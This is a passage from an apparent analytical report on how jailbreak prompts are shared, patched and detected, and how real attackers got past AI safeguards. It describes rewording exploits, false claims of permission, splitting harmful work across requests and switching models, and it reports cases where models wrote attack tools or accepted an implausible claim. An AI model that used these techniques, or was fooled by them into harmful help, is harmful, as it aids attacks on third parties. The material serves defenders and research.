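Another part of the paper gives much higher rates of 11.3% for items the researchers scored as low risk and 16.9% for those they scored as moderate risk. The paper bases these on 22,152 tests, exactly a ninth of the 199,368 it reports in total. This comparison most likely counts a rewording as successful if it worked on any of the nine models. If so, the overall rate is about 14% for an attacker who needs only one of the nine to answer. A person attacking Lex has to get past one particular model, so the lower figures are more relevant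 to Transurban.

It is tempting to conclude that Discord is the source of 43% of jailbreaks. The sampling doesn't support that, for several reasons:

- The share depends on where the software looked. The study names three Reddit communities, and r/ChatGPTJailbreak, which supplied more than half of the Reddit jailbreaks in Shen and colleagues' collection, isn't among them.
- The study covered no prompt-sharing websites, the leading source at the end of 2023, so it can't show whether the shift to them continued.
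- It was limited to public forums in English.
- The paper describes a filter that reduces a daily stream of 2.1 million posts to 2,800 qualifying items. It is hard to see how five months of such filtering left only 352 candidates.

The ranking of the platforms is also less certain than the paper's statistics suggest. Discord items had a success rate of 3.9% against Claude models (95% confidence interval 3.7% to 4.1%). An interval that narrow results from treating some 30,000 tests as independent, but they were all variations on the same 85 items. A few unusually good or bad items could have shifted the success rate beyond that interval. Gasmi and colleagues themselves describe the differences between platforms as small.

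In one study of public posts, researchers scored each item for risk from 0 to 100, and none exceeded 47. The researchers infer that the most dangerous techniques stay in criminal forums, state programmes or private research. That may well be true, but a sample of public posts can't show what private groups have. The scoring method may also explain part of the result. A third of the score measured how widely a community had adopted the item, so a powerful technique that few people had seen would have lost points.

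In the study, publicly posted English-language attacks, reworded automatically, seldom got a clearly harmful answer from these nine models in the first half of 2025. This is moderately good news for operators about attackers who use public prompts without much thought, but operators can infer little from it about attackers who test a dozen prompts and keep the best.

### The trade in 2026

More recent evidence comes mostly from companies that watch criminals online. Bitsight, a security company, studied underground activity between July 2025 and July 2026. Stevens's *New Bitsight Research Shows AI Abuse Is Moving Beyond the Jailbreak Prompt* reports jailbreak activity on forums, GitHub and Telegram, in direct messages and in marketplace-like conversations. Much of the early material was unverified and often didn't work. Old prompts still circulate, and one post advertising a free ChatGPT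 jailbreak had been active since 2023.

Bitsight found growing interest in repeatable jailbreak procedures. Users were experimenting with software that disguises a request, tries it on several models, resends it after a refusal and passes each part of a job to whichever model will do it. A buyer of such software doesn't need any one prompt to work reliably. Bitsight's *From Jailbreaks to Agentic Attacks* reports that criminals also want private prompts, models without safety training, coding agents and stolen access to AI services.

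The public summaries of this shift don't give the number of posts, the share of prompts that worked or the number of buyers. Bitsight also sells threat intelligence, so it may benefit if the threat looks large. The findings are good evidence that a market exists, but they are a weak basis for estimating its size.

The public communities have specialised too. Open Measures, which tracks extremist and criminal activity across platforms, found that people discover jailbreaks on 4chan, develop them together on Discord and sell them on Telegram. Its researcher Ryan Aliapoulios described the findings in IT Brew's *Research on AI jailbreakers reveals where they go to sell their wares* (2026). He said people also use X for promotion, often linking to the Discord groups, but called that part "more a subjective interpretation than a data one."

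Most people in these communities are probably not criminals. LiFO's *«Βλέπω ό,τι χειρότερο έχει γεννήσει η ανθρωπότητα»*, a Greek summary of a Guardian feature from April 2026, describes groups with thousands of members, whose motives include security work, curiosity and annoyance at the companies' filters. One person it profiles, Valen Tagliabue, jailbreaks models professionally and reports the flaws to their developers. An operator therefore can't infer a sender's intentions from a known exploit in its logs.

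Jailbreak methods shared for free can become part of a commercial product within months. Infosecurity Magazine's *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform* describes a seller who calls himself Trim, drawing on a report by the security company Cato Networks about his posts on a Russian-language forum. In March 2026 he posted a free tutorial on six ways around Claude's safeguards. In June he offered a commercial service that combined jailbroken Claude with a Chinese model and 14 ordinary scanning programs. By his account, a customer could enter a website's address and get a report on its weaknesses in under ten minutes.

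The service's customers need only an address and some money, whereas the tutorial's readers had to understand the techniques and adapt them. Trim's claims about performance are advertising, and Cato presents the case as an early example of a trend, which one seller can't establish. The case is still informative about costs, because Trim said he had bought access to Claude from a reseller on Telegram for $4. At that price, replacing ten banned accounts would cost $40, so a ban would barely delay him.

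Buyers in paid channels can't easily check that a prompt works, because a seller who demonstrates it gives it away. An untested prompt may have stopped working months ago. Hosted services avoid this problem by letting customers see results without seeing the prompt, which may be one reason the market is moving towards them. Hiding the prompt also keeps the exploit out of public view for longer. Some criminals don't use shared prompts.

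### Pliny's withheld method

Pliny the Liberator is the most prominent advocate of sharing jailbreaks openly. Latent Space's *Jailbreaking AGI* introduced Pliny in December 2025 as a leader of BT6, a group of 28 hackers committed to "radical transparency" and open-source AI security. Pliny had turned down a jailbreaking challenge from Anthropic.

In July 2026, however, Pliny said that he was withholding a universal method. Outsiders can't confirm that it exists or how well it works. Pliny's claims have been disputed before. Soon after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, he announced that he had "liberated" it, but SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic denied this was a real jailbreak. Fable 5 was designed to hand sensitive requests to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, so a screenshot of an alarming answer doesn't by itself prove that someone bypassed the safeguards.

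People might withhold a working jailbreak because it would be dangerous in other hands, or because publishing it would let the companies block it. The Spokesman-Review reports that some people hoard jailbreaks for the second reason. Either way, operators can't test their guardrails against the withheld prompts.

After AISI's results with GPT-5.6 Sol, it is reasonable to assume that somebody has an unpublished universal jailbreak for most leading models, whether or not Pliny is telling the truth. It is uncertain how many people have one and whether any of them would use it on a toll company's chat assistant. An unpublished jailbreak loses value each time its owner uses it where someone might record it, so the owner has a reason to save it for more valuable targets.

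### Whether to publish

People who want jailbreaks kept out of public view argue that publication helps those who could not have found them alone. Discovering a jailbreak takes far more skill than pasting one. In Shen and colleagues' tests, the best shared prompts let someone with no ability go from getting almost no answers to questions about illegal activities to getting answers to all of them. A published prompt also can't be recalled, and an operator with an old model or a weak guardrail may stay exposed to it long after the leading companies have fixed the problem.

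Those who favour publication reply that attackers already share this material among themselves, so secrecy mainly keeps defenders from learning about it. Shen and colleagues made this case when they released their own collection, acknowledging the risk of misuse but arguing that developers needed to know about the problem to build stronger safeguards. They also reported their findings to OpenAI, three other model developers and FlowGPT. By the time they submitted the paper, only one of the five, LMSYS, had acknowledged the report, although FlowGPT's security team had begun an investigation.

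The argument that the prompts were already public is strong, but it leaves out the effort of finding ones that work. A novice in 2023 would have had to search 14 places and sort through many that didn't. A single collection saves that effort, and a list of the best performers would save more. The collection also saves defenders the same effort. Transurban could run all 1,405 prompts against a test copy of Lex in a day or so, and any that worked would reveal a weakness that an unskilled customer could exploit. Passing the test would show only that Lex resists old public prompts.

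Defenders can also use jailbreaks to track progress without revealing them to attackers. 0DIN, a programme that pays people for reports of weaknesses, tests each new model against a private catalogue of jailbreaks. It found that 11 of them worked on Claude Fable 5, compared with 130 on Claude Opus 4.7. The 11 is a minimum, because Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 before testing finished. 0DIN sells a scanner based on its catalogue, so it benefits if people think private collections are valuable.

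Private reporting works only if the company acts on the report. According to The Spokesman-Review, the security company LayerX told Anthropic in spring 2026 about a simple way to get Claude to attack a computer network, and the method still worked weeks later. Blocking it might also have stopped companies from using Claude to test their own defences. Publicity puts pressure on a company to respond, but it can't remove the conflict between preventing attacks and allowing those tests.

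Publicity can also provoke the wrong response. In June 2026 the US government used an export control to ban Fable 5 after a report of a jailbreak. Willison (2026) quotes the security expert Katie Moussouris, who said that the researchers behind the report had asked the model to repair faulty code, then turned the repairs into test scripts through a long manual process. She argued that the ban harmed American defenders, who need models that repair security flaws. Anthropic has since made Fable 5 available again and drafted a scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks, which could help prevent a minor finding from causing that much disruption.

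Delayed publication is a compromise. Anthropic learned in August 2025 of a jailbreak, rated low severity by 0DIN (2026), that affected three Claude models, and the public saw it almost a year later. The delay gave Anthropic time to fix the problem before anyone could copy the published prompt. It was less helpful to the thousands of businesses that build on these models, because until then they couldn't test their own guardrails against the prompt unless they paid for access to it or found the flaw themselves.

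Much of the disagreement depends on how many people use a jailbreak because somebody published it, which none of these studies measured. Shen and colleagues counted posts and accounts that shared prompts, but most forum readers never post. The companies that run the models could make a reasonable estimate from their logs by counting the accounts that send a particular exploit in the weeks before and after it becomes public. If the number hardly changes, withholding prompts protects very few people, but if it jumps from a handful to thousands, the case for waiting until a fix is ready becomes much stronger.

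## How long a shared jailbreak keeps working

Companies block the jailbreak prompts they find among those that people post online, users alter them, and the companies then have to block the altered versions. A prompt stops working at different times in different products because each product has its own model and guardrail.

### The exploit and the payload

Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *JailbreaksOverTime*, write a malicious prompt x as an exploit e, the reusable text, joined to a payload p, the forbidden request:

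x = e ∥ p

The exploits on JailbreakChat, a website that collected jailbreaks in 2023, contained a placeholder that visitors only had to replace with their own request. Visitors could use an exploit without knowing why it worked, even for requests its author hadn't anticipated.

The fixed text also makes the prompt easier to catch. Thousands of people may send the same exploit with different payloads, so a filter that recognises the exploit can block every request that uses it, including requests nobody has made before. The exploit is usually long as well. Jailbreak prompts in Shen and colleagues' collection averaged 555 tokens, about one and a half times the length of ordinary shared prompts.

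Some jailbreaks can't be divided this way. Piet and colleagues removed 1,036 prompts from their data because they were mostly long role-play stories that led to one kind of explicit content and couldn't be used for any other request. Such a prompt is less useful to strangers, and training a filter to recognize it helps less.

### Patching and rewording in 2023

Usually, someone finds an exploit and posts it, and other people try it and pass it on if it works. When the company notices, it updates its model or filter, and users then change the wording until the exploit works again. Prompts based on the original DAN exploit went through this cycle from January to October 2023 and then stopped spreading. Shen and colleagues say this was probably because companies kept patching the exploit. Jailbreak prompts were longest in June, September and November of that year, when OpenAI released updated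 models. Users may have been adding text to overcome the new defences, although longer prompts were not reliably more successful.

Shen and colleagues sent the same 55 jailbreak prompts from the largest families to three versions of GPT-3.5. They also sent the forbidden questions without a jailbreak prompt.

| Version of GPT-3.5 | Question alone | Average of the 55 prompts | Most effective prompt |
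|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 41.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% |
| June 2023 | 41.3% | 67.1% | 99.7% |
| November 2023 | 41.6% | 10.3% | 47.7% |

The June update made almost no difference. After the November update, 39 of the 55 prompts worked less than 10% of the time, and a typical one got fewer answers than asking the question directly. The model was no stricter about the questions themselves, but it refused even harmless ones, such as the sum of 1 and 1, when the researchers attached the failed prompts. OpenAI had apparently added a safeguard that recognised the jailbreak prompts and rejected any question attached to them.

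The researchers then reworded the prompts by translating them into Chinese and back, having a language model paraphrase them, or adding a few random misspellings. The success rate of the most effective prompts rose from 47.7% to between 51.7% and 85.7%, depending on the method, and it usually took fewer than four rewordings to improve on the original rate. The average across all 55 prompts rose only to between 26.9% and 38.8%, still worse than asking plainly. So the patch made most of the popular prompts useless, but a patient amateur could still get the best ones working again.

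It also missed some obscure prompts. Among 129 prompts from the smaller families, three still worked more than 80% of the time without rewording.

### How a detector goes out of date

A detector that screens prompts before they reach the model also needs updating. To measure how quickly such a detector goes out of date, Piet and colleagues collected 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts dated between February and December 2023. The harmless prompts came from real conversations with chatbots.

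About 3,000 of the jailbreaks are simulated uses of 76 exploits from archived copies of JailbreakChat. For each day, the researchers drew ten exploits at random. Half the draws favoured exploits with the most votes, to imitate novices, and the other half favoured those gaining votes fastest, to imitate experienced users. Most of the remaining jailbreaks came from Shen and colleagues' collection, which Piet and colleagues relabelled. They gave nearly every exploit a different payload, so that a detector couldn't succeed by memorising the harmful requests.

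A detector that they trained on the first month and then left unchanged missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. They compared it with a detector that used self-training, which repeats four steps each week:

1. The current detector labels all the prompts from the past week as harmless or malicious.
2. The software adds them to the training data and treats the labels as correct.
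3. It trains a new detector on all the data collected so far.
4. The new detector screens the next week's prompts.

With the false-alarm rate set at 0.1%, the self-trained detector missed 0.3% of jailbreaks over the whole period, compared with 4.2% for the fixed one. Paying people to label every prompt each week would have produced the same miss rate as self-training. Self-training worked because popular exploits changed slowly enough for the old detector to label each week's prompts correctly.

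Self-training needs enough human labels to start with. When the researchers began with one week of human labels instead of a month, the self-trained detector caught 97.5% of jailbreaks at a 1% false-alarm rate, while a detector that never updated caught 98.0%. The self-trained detector probably did worse because it had trained on its own labeling mistakes.

These results are probably better than an operator would get in practice. Each of the 76 exploits appears about 40 times on average, so the test mostly measures how well a detector recognises text that many people copy. The proportion of jailbreaks is also unusually high, at about one prompt in six. Suppose a toll company's assistant receives 100,000 messages, ten of which are jailbreaks. A detector with a 0.1% false-alarm rate would label about 100 harmless messages as malicious, along with the ten real attacks. Self-training would then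 treat all 110 as jailbreaks, although about nine in ten would be harmless. An operator in this position would need a person to check at least the flagged messages.

Piet and colleagues also assume that attackers don't know about the detector or don't change their prompts to avoid it. This assumption is reasonable for people who copy prompts from a website, but it excludes those who reword prompts after a patch. An attacker who knew that the detector trained on its own labels could also send it misleading examples.

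### Testing what an exploit does

Self-training can fail when a completely new kind of exploit appears, because the old detector may label it harmless and the next detector is then trained on that wrong label. Piet and colleagues' second method, active monitoring, tests whether a suspected exploit works with other payloads and ignores its wording.

The process begins only after a model has given a harmful answer. A language model separates the user's prompt into exploit and payload, correctly about 95% of the time. The software then adds the exploit to ten other requests, each for a different kind of harm, and sends them to a small test model. If the answers contain at least five kinds of harm, the software classes the prompt as a universal jailbreak. Counting kinds of harm helps exclude single-purpose stories, which tend to produce the same harmful content whatever the new request is.

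Active monitoring caught 95.9% of the jailbreaks that had produced harmful answers, with a 1% false-alarm rate. It did worse than the self-trained detector on familiar prompts but much better on two automated attacks that were absent from the training data. It caught 59% of the prompts from one attack and 40% from the other, while the self-trained detector caught 12% and 9%.

The cost is that somebody has to succeed before the monitor can learn anything. Like a late ban, it protects only against later attempts.

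### What the DecipherGuard experiment measured

Yang and colleagues trained DecipherGuard to recognise ten public attack techniques. They applied each technique to 1,879 unsafe requests, producing 18,790 jailbreak prompts, and added 2,000 safe prompts to measure false alarms.

Existing guardrails did much worse on disguised requests. LlamaGuard blocked 81.64% of the plain requests but 57.48% of the jailbreak prompts, and the rate for OpenAI's moderation service fell from 76.64% to 39.19%. DecipherGuard improved most on prompts that hid the request in an encoding, a simple cipher or a less widely supported language. For one common encoding, it blocked 98.74% of prompts, compared with 2.55% for LlamaGuard.

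The paper gives two figures for DecipherGuard's overall success. Its introduction says that the guardrail blocked 92.09% of jailbreak prompts, while the results section says 94.05%. The combined score in the paper helps to show which is right. Yang and colleagues define it as

score = √(D × (1 − F)),

where D is the share of unsafe prompts blocked and F is the share of safe prompts blocked by mistake. They report a score of 96.44%. With D at 92.09%, the score could not exceed 95.96% even if there were no false alarms at all. With D at 94.05%, the reported score implies a false-alarm rate of about 1.1%, which is plausible, so the higher figure is probably the correct one.

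The same calculation for LlamaGuard gives a false-alarm rate of about 0.1%. The paper's figures imply that DecipherGuard blocks about 1,000 more honest messages per 100,000 than LlamaGuard, although the paper says DecipherGuard reduces false alarms. Nearly all of the increase appears to come from the extra training, since adding only the decoding step leaves the implied rate at about 0.1%. An operator worried about annoying customers could start with the decoding step, which by itself raised the share of jailbreak prompts blocked from 57.65% to 76.23%.

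Yang and colleagues trained and tested DecipherGuard on the same ten techniques, so the result applies only to techniques it was trained on. Training it to block those took only 58 minutes on two consumer graphics cards and 940 jailbreak prompts.

### How fast a defender can respond

A defender may need only a few examples of a new technique to train a filter against it. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) took one successful prompt from each of six kinds of attack and had a language model write 1,000 imitations of each kind. Training a filter on these imitations cut the success rate of new prompts of the same kinds by a factor of more than 240, and that of modified versions not included in the training by a factor of more than 15. These reductions would bring a 60% success rate below 0.25% and 4%, respectively.

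Sangfor, a Chinese security company, now uses a similar process in a commercial guardrail. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company's staff collect new jailbreak techniques from customers, internal tests, research papers and security forums. Once they confirm that a technique gets past the guardrail, they supply at least 30 examples, and software generates training data and updates the guardrail. An update takes 16 to 24 hours, compared with 40 to 90 hours by hand.

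Between April and June 2026, the company found 15 new threats that its guardrail had missed. Some were jailbreak techniques and others were harmful subjects the guardrail had never covered. The automated process dealt with 14. It failed on an attack in a language that the models generating the training data handle poorly, and staff took over.

The training data includes harmless requests written in the same disguise as the harmful ones. This prevents the problem Shen and colleagues saw with GPT-3.5, which refused to do a simple sum when an exploit was attached. In a test of role-play prompts, Sangfor's guardrail wrongly blocked 66.87% of the harmless ones before its update for such prompts and 1.71% afterwards. The updated guardrail still caught about 98% of the harmful ones.

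The 16 to 24 hours don't include the time needed to discover that a technique works. If that takes ten days, the faster process reduces the total exposure to about 11 days, from between roughly 12 and 14. An operator in that position would gain more by noticing attacks sooner, for example by watching the forums where prompts tend to appear before they reach the websites.

### Old prompts and newer models

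*JailMeter* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reran 11 published attack methods on 12 models from the Llama and GPT families and found that success rates tended to fall with each new generation. Several methods also did much worse than first reported, partly because the paper counted an attack as successful only if the answer fully met the original request. Stricter scoring alone can therefore make a method seem to have become less effective over time.

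Public prompts can last much longer on small models that anyone can download. *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) reports tests of 73 prompts from sources including Reddit, Discord, GitHub and research papers. Of the runs that finished, 49 of 53 succeeded against a small Gemma model and 36 of 52 against a small Llama model, but only 8 of 55 against a small Qwen model.

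According to *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026), only 151 of 3,212 prompts (4.7%) succeeded at least nine times in ten on all 12 models tested. Prompts that were reliable on one model were least likely to be reliable on another when the two were fine-tuned from different base models. Replacing a product's base model could therefore disable many shared prompts without a deliberate patch, though it could also make the product vulnerable to others.

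None of these studies tracked individual prompts from posting until they stopped working on a current commercial product. The 2023 results suggest that a popular exploit kept working on a major service for months, and Sangfor's experience suggests that a well-staffed defender can now cut this to days once it knows about the exploit. Neither gives a typical figure for 2026.

### What a defender can and cannot collect

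Operators can train a filter on prompts from the same repositories that attackers use, and this may help even against some techniques the filter has not seen. In *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks*, Hawkins, Pramar and colleagues (2025) trained a detector on public prompts from 2023, leaving out one type of jailbreak at a time, and tested it on the omitted type. The detector caught every prompt in two of the five types and missed 4% in two others. It missed 8% of the prompts that made a moral argument for breaking the rules, the type least like the rest.

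The miss rate for a really new technique would probably be higher. Hawkins and colleagues used software to sort most of the prompts into types, so some examples of the excluded type may have remained in the training data. All the prompts also came from the same period and often shared phrases.

*Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (Qian, Cui and colleagues, 2026) addresses the harder problem of detecting when attackers start using a method outside the collection. Its software compares recent attack prompts with each known method and raises an alarm when none matches well. The two versions tested detected 46% and 65% of new methods. Both versions read the model's internal activity, which an operator renting a closed model such as Claude can't access.

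A public collection can't include prompts that people keep private or that nobody has written yet. It is also unlikely to include prompts designed for a particular company's rules, such as one that persuades a toll assistant to cancel a fine. To find these, Transurban would have to rely on its own testers and on conversations that customers or staff report. Collections of single prompts also contain little information about attacks that develop over a conversation. Piet and colleagues left these attacks out of their study, and Sangfor's update process doesn't yet handle them.

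An operator should keep testing old exploits after they stop working. A new model or a changed system prompt could make one work again, and thousands of people may still have a copy.

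## How attackers seen in practice compare with the model

The attacker in the DecipherGuard threat model finds or writes a special prompt and refines it until it jailbreaks the system. Filters trained on shared exploits depend on much the same assumption, since they look for text that many attackers reuse.

Some real attackers behave this way. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an AI lab that wanted to copy Claude's hidden reasoning to train a rival model. The lab sent more than 12,000 requests, each using a different technique. Claude rejected the vast majority. The lab then ran a much larger operation using the few techniques that had worked. But most of the attackers in a recent collection of leaked chat logs did nothing so elaborate.

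### The Cisco Talos logs

In August 2026 Cisco's threat research group, Talos, published an analysis of prompt logs from attackers' own machines. The logs came from coding assistants such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini, which write software, can run commands for the user and record the prompts they receive. According to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics*, the attackers had exposed the files online by mistake.

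The analysts found some people using AI to write malicious software and others using it to run fraud and similar operations on a larger scale. A third group looked for security flaws, sometimes with the owner's permission and sometimes apparently without it.

Attackers got past the models' restrictions mainly by claiming to have permission, presenting the work as a competition or an authorised test, or dividing it into smaller requests. The analysts found no sophisticated encoding. An unverified claim of permission was usually enough. An attacker who relies on one doesn't need a forum or a collection of exploits, and often doesn't need to refine the attack.

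### A novice and a bulk mailer

One attacker asked a model to write software for denial-of-service attacks, which knock a website offline by flooding it with traffic from many machines. The attacker said the software would test the defences of a home network. After some questions about the target, the model wrote the software. The attacker clearly understood little of the code. They revealed their real purpose when they complained that machines under their control were failing to connect. They appeared to control nearly 2,000 Android televisions.

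The model then began to refuse, and it kept refusing while the attacker insisted that the devices were their own virtual machines, but it had already delivered the basic tool. Cisco Talos fairly counts this as a failure of the guardrails. Still, each late refusal slowed this attacker, who depended on the model for every repair. An experienced programmer could have repaired the unfinished code without it. The analysis describes no attack carried out with the tool.

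The model wrote nearly all the code for another attacker's bulk-email system, which the attacker ran to find out which of tens of millions of old addresses still worked. The system sent each address a harmless-looking notice about a privacy policy and recorded whether it arrived.

When the operator raised legality, the model objected that a notice about "your account" would mislead the recipients, who had never signed up with the operator's website. It called the plan "phishing-adjacent" and kept its main objection during an argument about US spam law. The operator then claimed that the addresses belonged to former users of the site. Based on that claim alone, the model reversed its assessment and wrote that "the ethical question evaporates."

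The model already had evidence against the claim. Several sets of addresses carried the names of unrelated companies and games, including 20 million records under the name of the Indian grocer BigBasket. The model explained the names away as internal labels, an excuse the operator had not offered. It would have needed outside information to establish who the recipients were, but it could have found the contradiction in the files it had.

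A privacy notice contains nothing that a guardrail would block. The harm came from who received it and why, so a test that only checks the model's replies for forbidden content would have recorded no breach.

### How representative the logs are

This collection includes only attackers who exposed their own files, so it leaves out careful ones, who may use methods that the analysts never saw. It probably also under-represents projects that a model refused at the outset, since their owners had fewer files to leave on a server.

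The analysis found that claims of permission usually worked, but it gives no totals for attackers, requests or refusals from which to calculate a rate. Cisco also sells guardrails, so it has a commercial interest in the conclusion that models' built-in guardrails are weak. Nick Biasini, a senior technical leader in the group, told Axios that companies should build their own guardrails.

Some cases are less bleak than the summary, because the model sometimes asked for proof of authorisation. One person, apparently hoping to earn money from bug reports, asked a model to test a company's systems. The model cited US computer crime law and asked for a link to the company's bounty programme or a written agreement. At other times the same person got further by repeating that the work was for a bounty. A Portuguese-speaking operator had similarly mixed results over 64 sessions. The model refused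 to run one attack on a live website without written authorisation, but elsewhere it accepted short claims of ownership and helped with password guessing and other attacks. One log records about 1.9 million password guesses and no successful login.

Claims of permission are also often true. Another user in the collection had apparently joined a real private testing programme and listed which systems were in scope. The model helped this person document more than 40 findings. Suppose 1,000 people tell a coding assistant that they own the server they want to test, and 20 of them are lying. Refusing everyone would stop the assistant from helping the 20 attackers, but it would also turn away 980 honest customers. Biasini told Axios that models are "in a tough spot" because some people do this work for a living.

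A customer assistant rarely faces this dilemma. Nobody needs Lex to test a server, so Transurban can refuse such requests whoever makes them. The claims that matter to a toll company are about accounts and money, such as a customer saying that an employee has already agreed to cancel a fine. Transurban can check that claim against its own records, whereas the developer of a coding assistant usually can't verify a claim about somebody's server.

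### What the AI companies see

The companies that run the models can usually read everything an account has sent, including requests the model refused. But they report only on accounts they have noticed, and they can't follow attackers who move elsewhere.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that the company's models consistently refused openly malicious requests. A Russian-speaking malware developer instead asked for pieces of code that also have innocent uses, then probably assembled them outside ChatGPT, where OpenAI could not verify what happened.

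That is compatible with the much less reassuring account from Cisco Talos, because a model can refuse nearly every open request for malware and still write most of the malware in parts. Anthropic reports a case in which both happened. An Iranian attacker wanted software for spying on people in Iran, and Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests. Its safeguards were less consistent when the attacker divided the work among smaller, later sessions, and the attacker used Claude to build a program that recorded keystrokes and took screenshots on a victim's computer. A test of only open requests would have scored Claude at about 90% without showing how the attacker got the software.

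A case from Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) comes closer to the trial-and-error loop. An attacker linked to China asked Gemini to find weaknesses in a computer system that the attacker had already compromised. Gemini refused, then helped when the attacker claimed to be taking part in a hacking competition. According to Google, the attacker kept using this cover story for several weeks. However, Google's analysts acknowledge that the same prompts from a real contestant would have been harmless.

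Each company sees little of how attackers use its competitors' models. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes criminals who planned to exploit a previously unknown flaw in a popular administration tool. The analysts were highly confident that the criminals had used an AI model, but did not believe it was Google's Gemini. They had no prompts to read and judged from the style of the code, which included an invented severity score. This evidence doesn't show whether the criminals needed a jailbreak.

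| Source | What it can observe | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Cisco Talos | Prompts and working files that attackers exposed by accident | Careful attackers, and projects that ended with a refusal |
| Anthropic and OpenAI | Prompts from accounts that they caught | Accounts that they did not notice, and work done elsewhere |
| Google Threat Intelligence Group | Prompts to Gemini, and malicious code found during investigations | Prompts sent to other companies' models |

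None of these sources gives a reliable estimate of how common each method is. Anthropic says its cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it chose the most notable and novel ones. The companies also have an interest in showing that their safeguards work, although Anthropic's report includes several failures. In one, Claude refused to write a weekly surveillance report for a user linked to Chinese police, but after further prompting it produced guidance that named ten private citizens as targets.

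### The skill that matters

Cisco Talos concludes that what attackers can achieve with AI depends largely on the skill they already have. Anthropic argues that people no longer need advanced skills to carry out sophisticated attacks, and points to individuals who ran campaigns that would once have needed a team. One French-speaking activist gained access to the internal systems of at least 14 organisations and built a search engine for stolen personal data.

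Much of the disagreement comes from how cases were selected. Anthropic's report leaves out unremarkable misuse, so a novice who struggled with a half-working tool would be unlikely to appear in it. The leaked logs include such people. In a broader analysis, Anthropic examined 832 accounts that it had banned between March 2025 and March 2026 for breaking its rules on cyberattacks. It found that orchestration, rather than technical skill, now separates high-risk attackers from low-risk ones. This is evidence about which accounts are dangerous, but it doesn't establish that a beginner could match an expert who orchestrates AI just as well.

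Attackers' skills varied from case to case. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) describes a criminal with only basic coding skills who was selling ransomware written with AI that year. But the groups in the 2026 report who used Claude for weapons software already had access to the hardware and expertise in it. Cisco Talos rates the bulk mailer as an intermediate-to-advanced mail operator and a novice-to-intermediate programmer. This person understood how email providers judge a sender and contributed several design ideas, but could not get the messages' digital signatures to work, and Gmail began to limit their mail.

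The only attacker knowledge that the DecipherGuard threat model describes is knowledge of the target system, such as which model it uses. None of these cases depended on that kind of knowledge. The mail operator benefited from knowing about email, and the weapons groups benefited from knowing about weapons. A software operator who asks what an attacker knows should therefore also ask what the attacker could do with the model's answer.

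### False context

The first thing missing from the threat model is an attacker who lies about the situation but otherwise writes plainly. This attacker's reusable exploit may be a single ordinary sentence, similar to ones that thousands of honest users write, so a filter trained to catch it would block those users as well.

The false context can also come from the system prompt. Anthropic's 2026 report describes a China-based company that ran more than 20 dating apps and used Claude to play many of the people on them. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 invented characters talked to at least 25,000 people, who paid to keep the conversations going. The company's system prompt looked like the instructions for an ordinary role-play product. No single conversation revealed the payments or the deception, and Claude stayed in character in nearly every exchange Anthropic sampled.

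In this case the operator attacked its users, whereas the DecipherGuard threat model treats the operator as the defender. Leaving out malicious operators makes sense for Transurban, which is protecting its own assistant, but it would be a serious mistake for Anthropic, which has to consider that any business paying to use Claude might be lying about its product.

### Harm spread over many requests

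Most guardrail tests score one prompt or one conversation. An attacker can divide a project so that no single request looks harmful, and the division may be natural, because programmers break large jobs into small ones anyway. Anthropic encountered the same difficulty with a Russian buyer who was evading trade controls. Each request for a price or a supplier's details looked mundane on its own, although the buyer also used Claude to write briefings that openly described the evasion.

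A simple calculation shows how much this helps. Suppose that a model refuses an open request for a harmful program 90% of the time. The attacker divides the work into ten parts, and the model refuses each part with a probability of only 5%. If the refusals are independent, the chance that all ten parts go through at the first attempt is

0.95^10 ≈ 60%,

compared with 10% for the open request. The attacker still has to know how to divide the work and put the parts together, which is one reason skill continues to matter.

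Account monitoring can help. OpenAI says it looks for patterns of behaviour because many individual requests fall into a "gray zone" between innocent and malicious use. But an attacker who spreads the work over several accounts or companies leaves only part of the pattern with each. A future version of Lex could face a simple form of this problem if someone with 200 stolen customer logins asked for one travel history in each session. Every request would pass the login check and look like an ordinary customer's question, so Transurban would have to look across accounts to notice anything wrong.

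### Switching to another model

Attackers in these records could also take a refused request to a different model, an option that the trial-and-error loop leaves out. One Spanish-speaking attacker spent a long time trying to persuade a model to look for flaws in apps that run inside the messaging service Telegram. The attacker then switched to a model without safety restrictions, which did the work readily. Cisco Talos reports that the resulting AI agent copied a database with details of more than 1,300 users from at least one app.

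Some attackers automate the switch between models. Anthropic found a service for life-science researchers in countries where it does not offer Claude. The service's developer had set it up to send biology requests to more permissive models when Claude would refuse them. In May 2026, Anthropic banned the accounts it had linked to the service, but the developer returned within days.

Switching models also makes it easier to divide up a project. In the example above, suppose the attacker sends each refused part to a second model that also refuses 5% of the time, independently of the first. Both models then refuse a given part only 0.25% of the time, and the chance of completing all ten parts rises from 60% to about 98%. Real models probably refuse some of the same requests, so the gain would be smaller.

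An operation can go ahead even if the model refuses to help plan it. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT in October 2025 to help plan a campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi. ChatGPT refused, but about two weeks later the same user asked it to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign. The user's other reports mentioned Chinese models running on the organisation's own computers, though it isn't certain that those models planned this campaign. An attack success rate would count the exchange as a successful defence. The campaign achieved very little, with single-digit view counts for its YouTube videos.

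Still, attackers lose capability when they switch to a weaker model. A researcher working on bird flu used two of Anthropic's less capable models because the safeguards on the stronger ones blocked the work. Anthropic estimates that these models gave limited help, mostly with clerical tasks, planning and data analysis. Criminals also continue to pay for access to leading commercial products. *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that underground prices for stolen AI accounts more than doubled on average in 2026. These buyers would have little reason to pay more for accounts on restricted models if unrestricted ones did everything they wanted.

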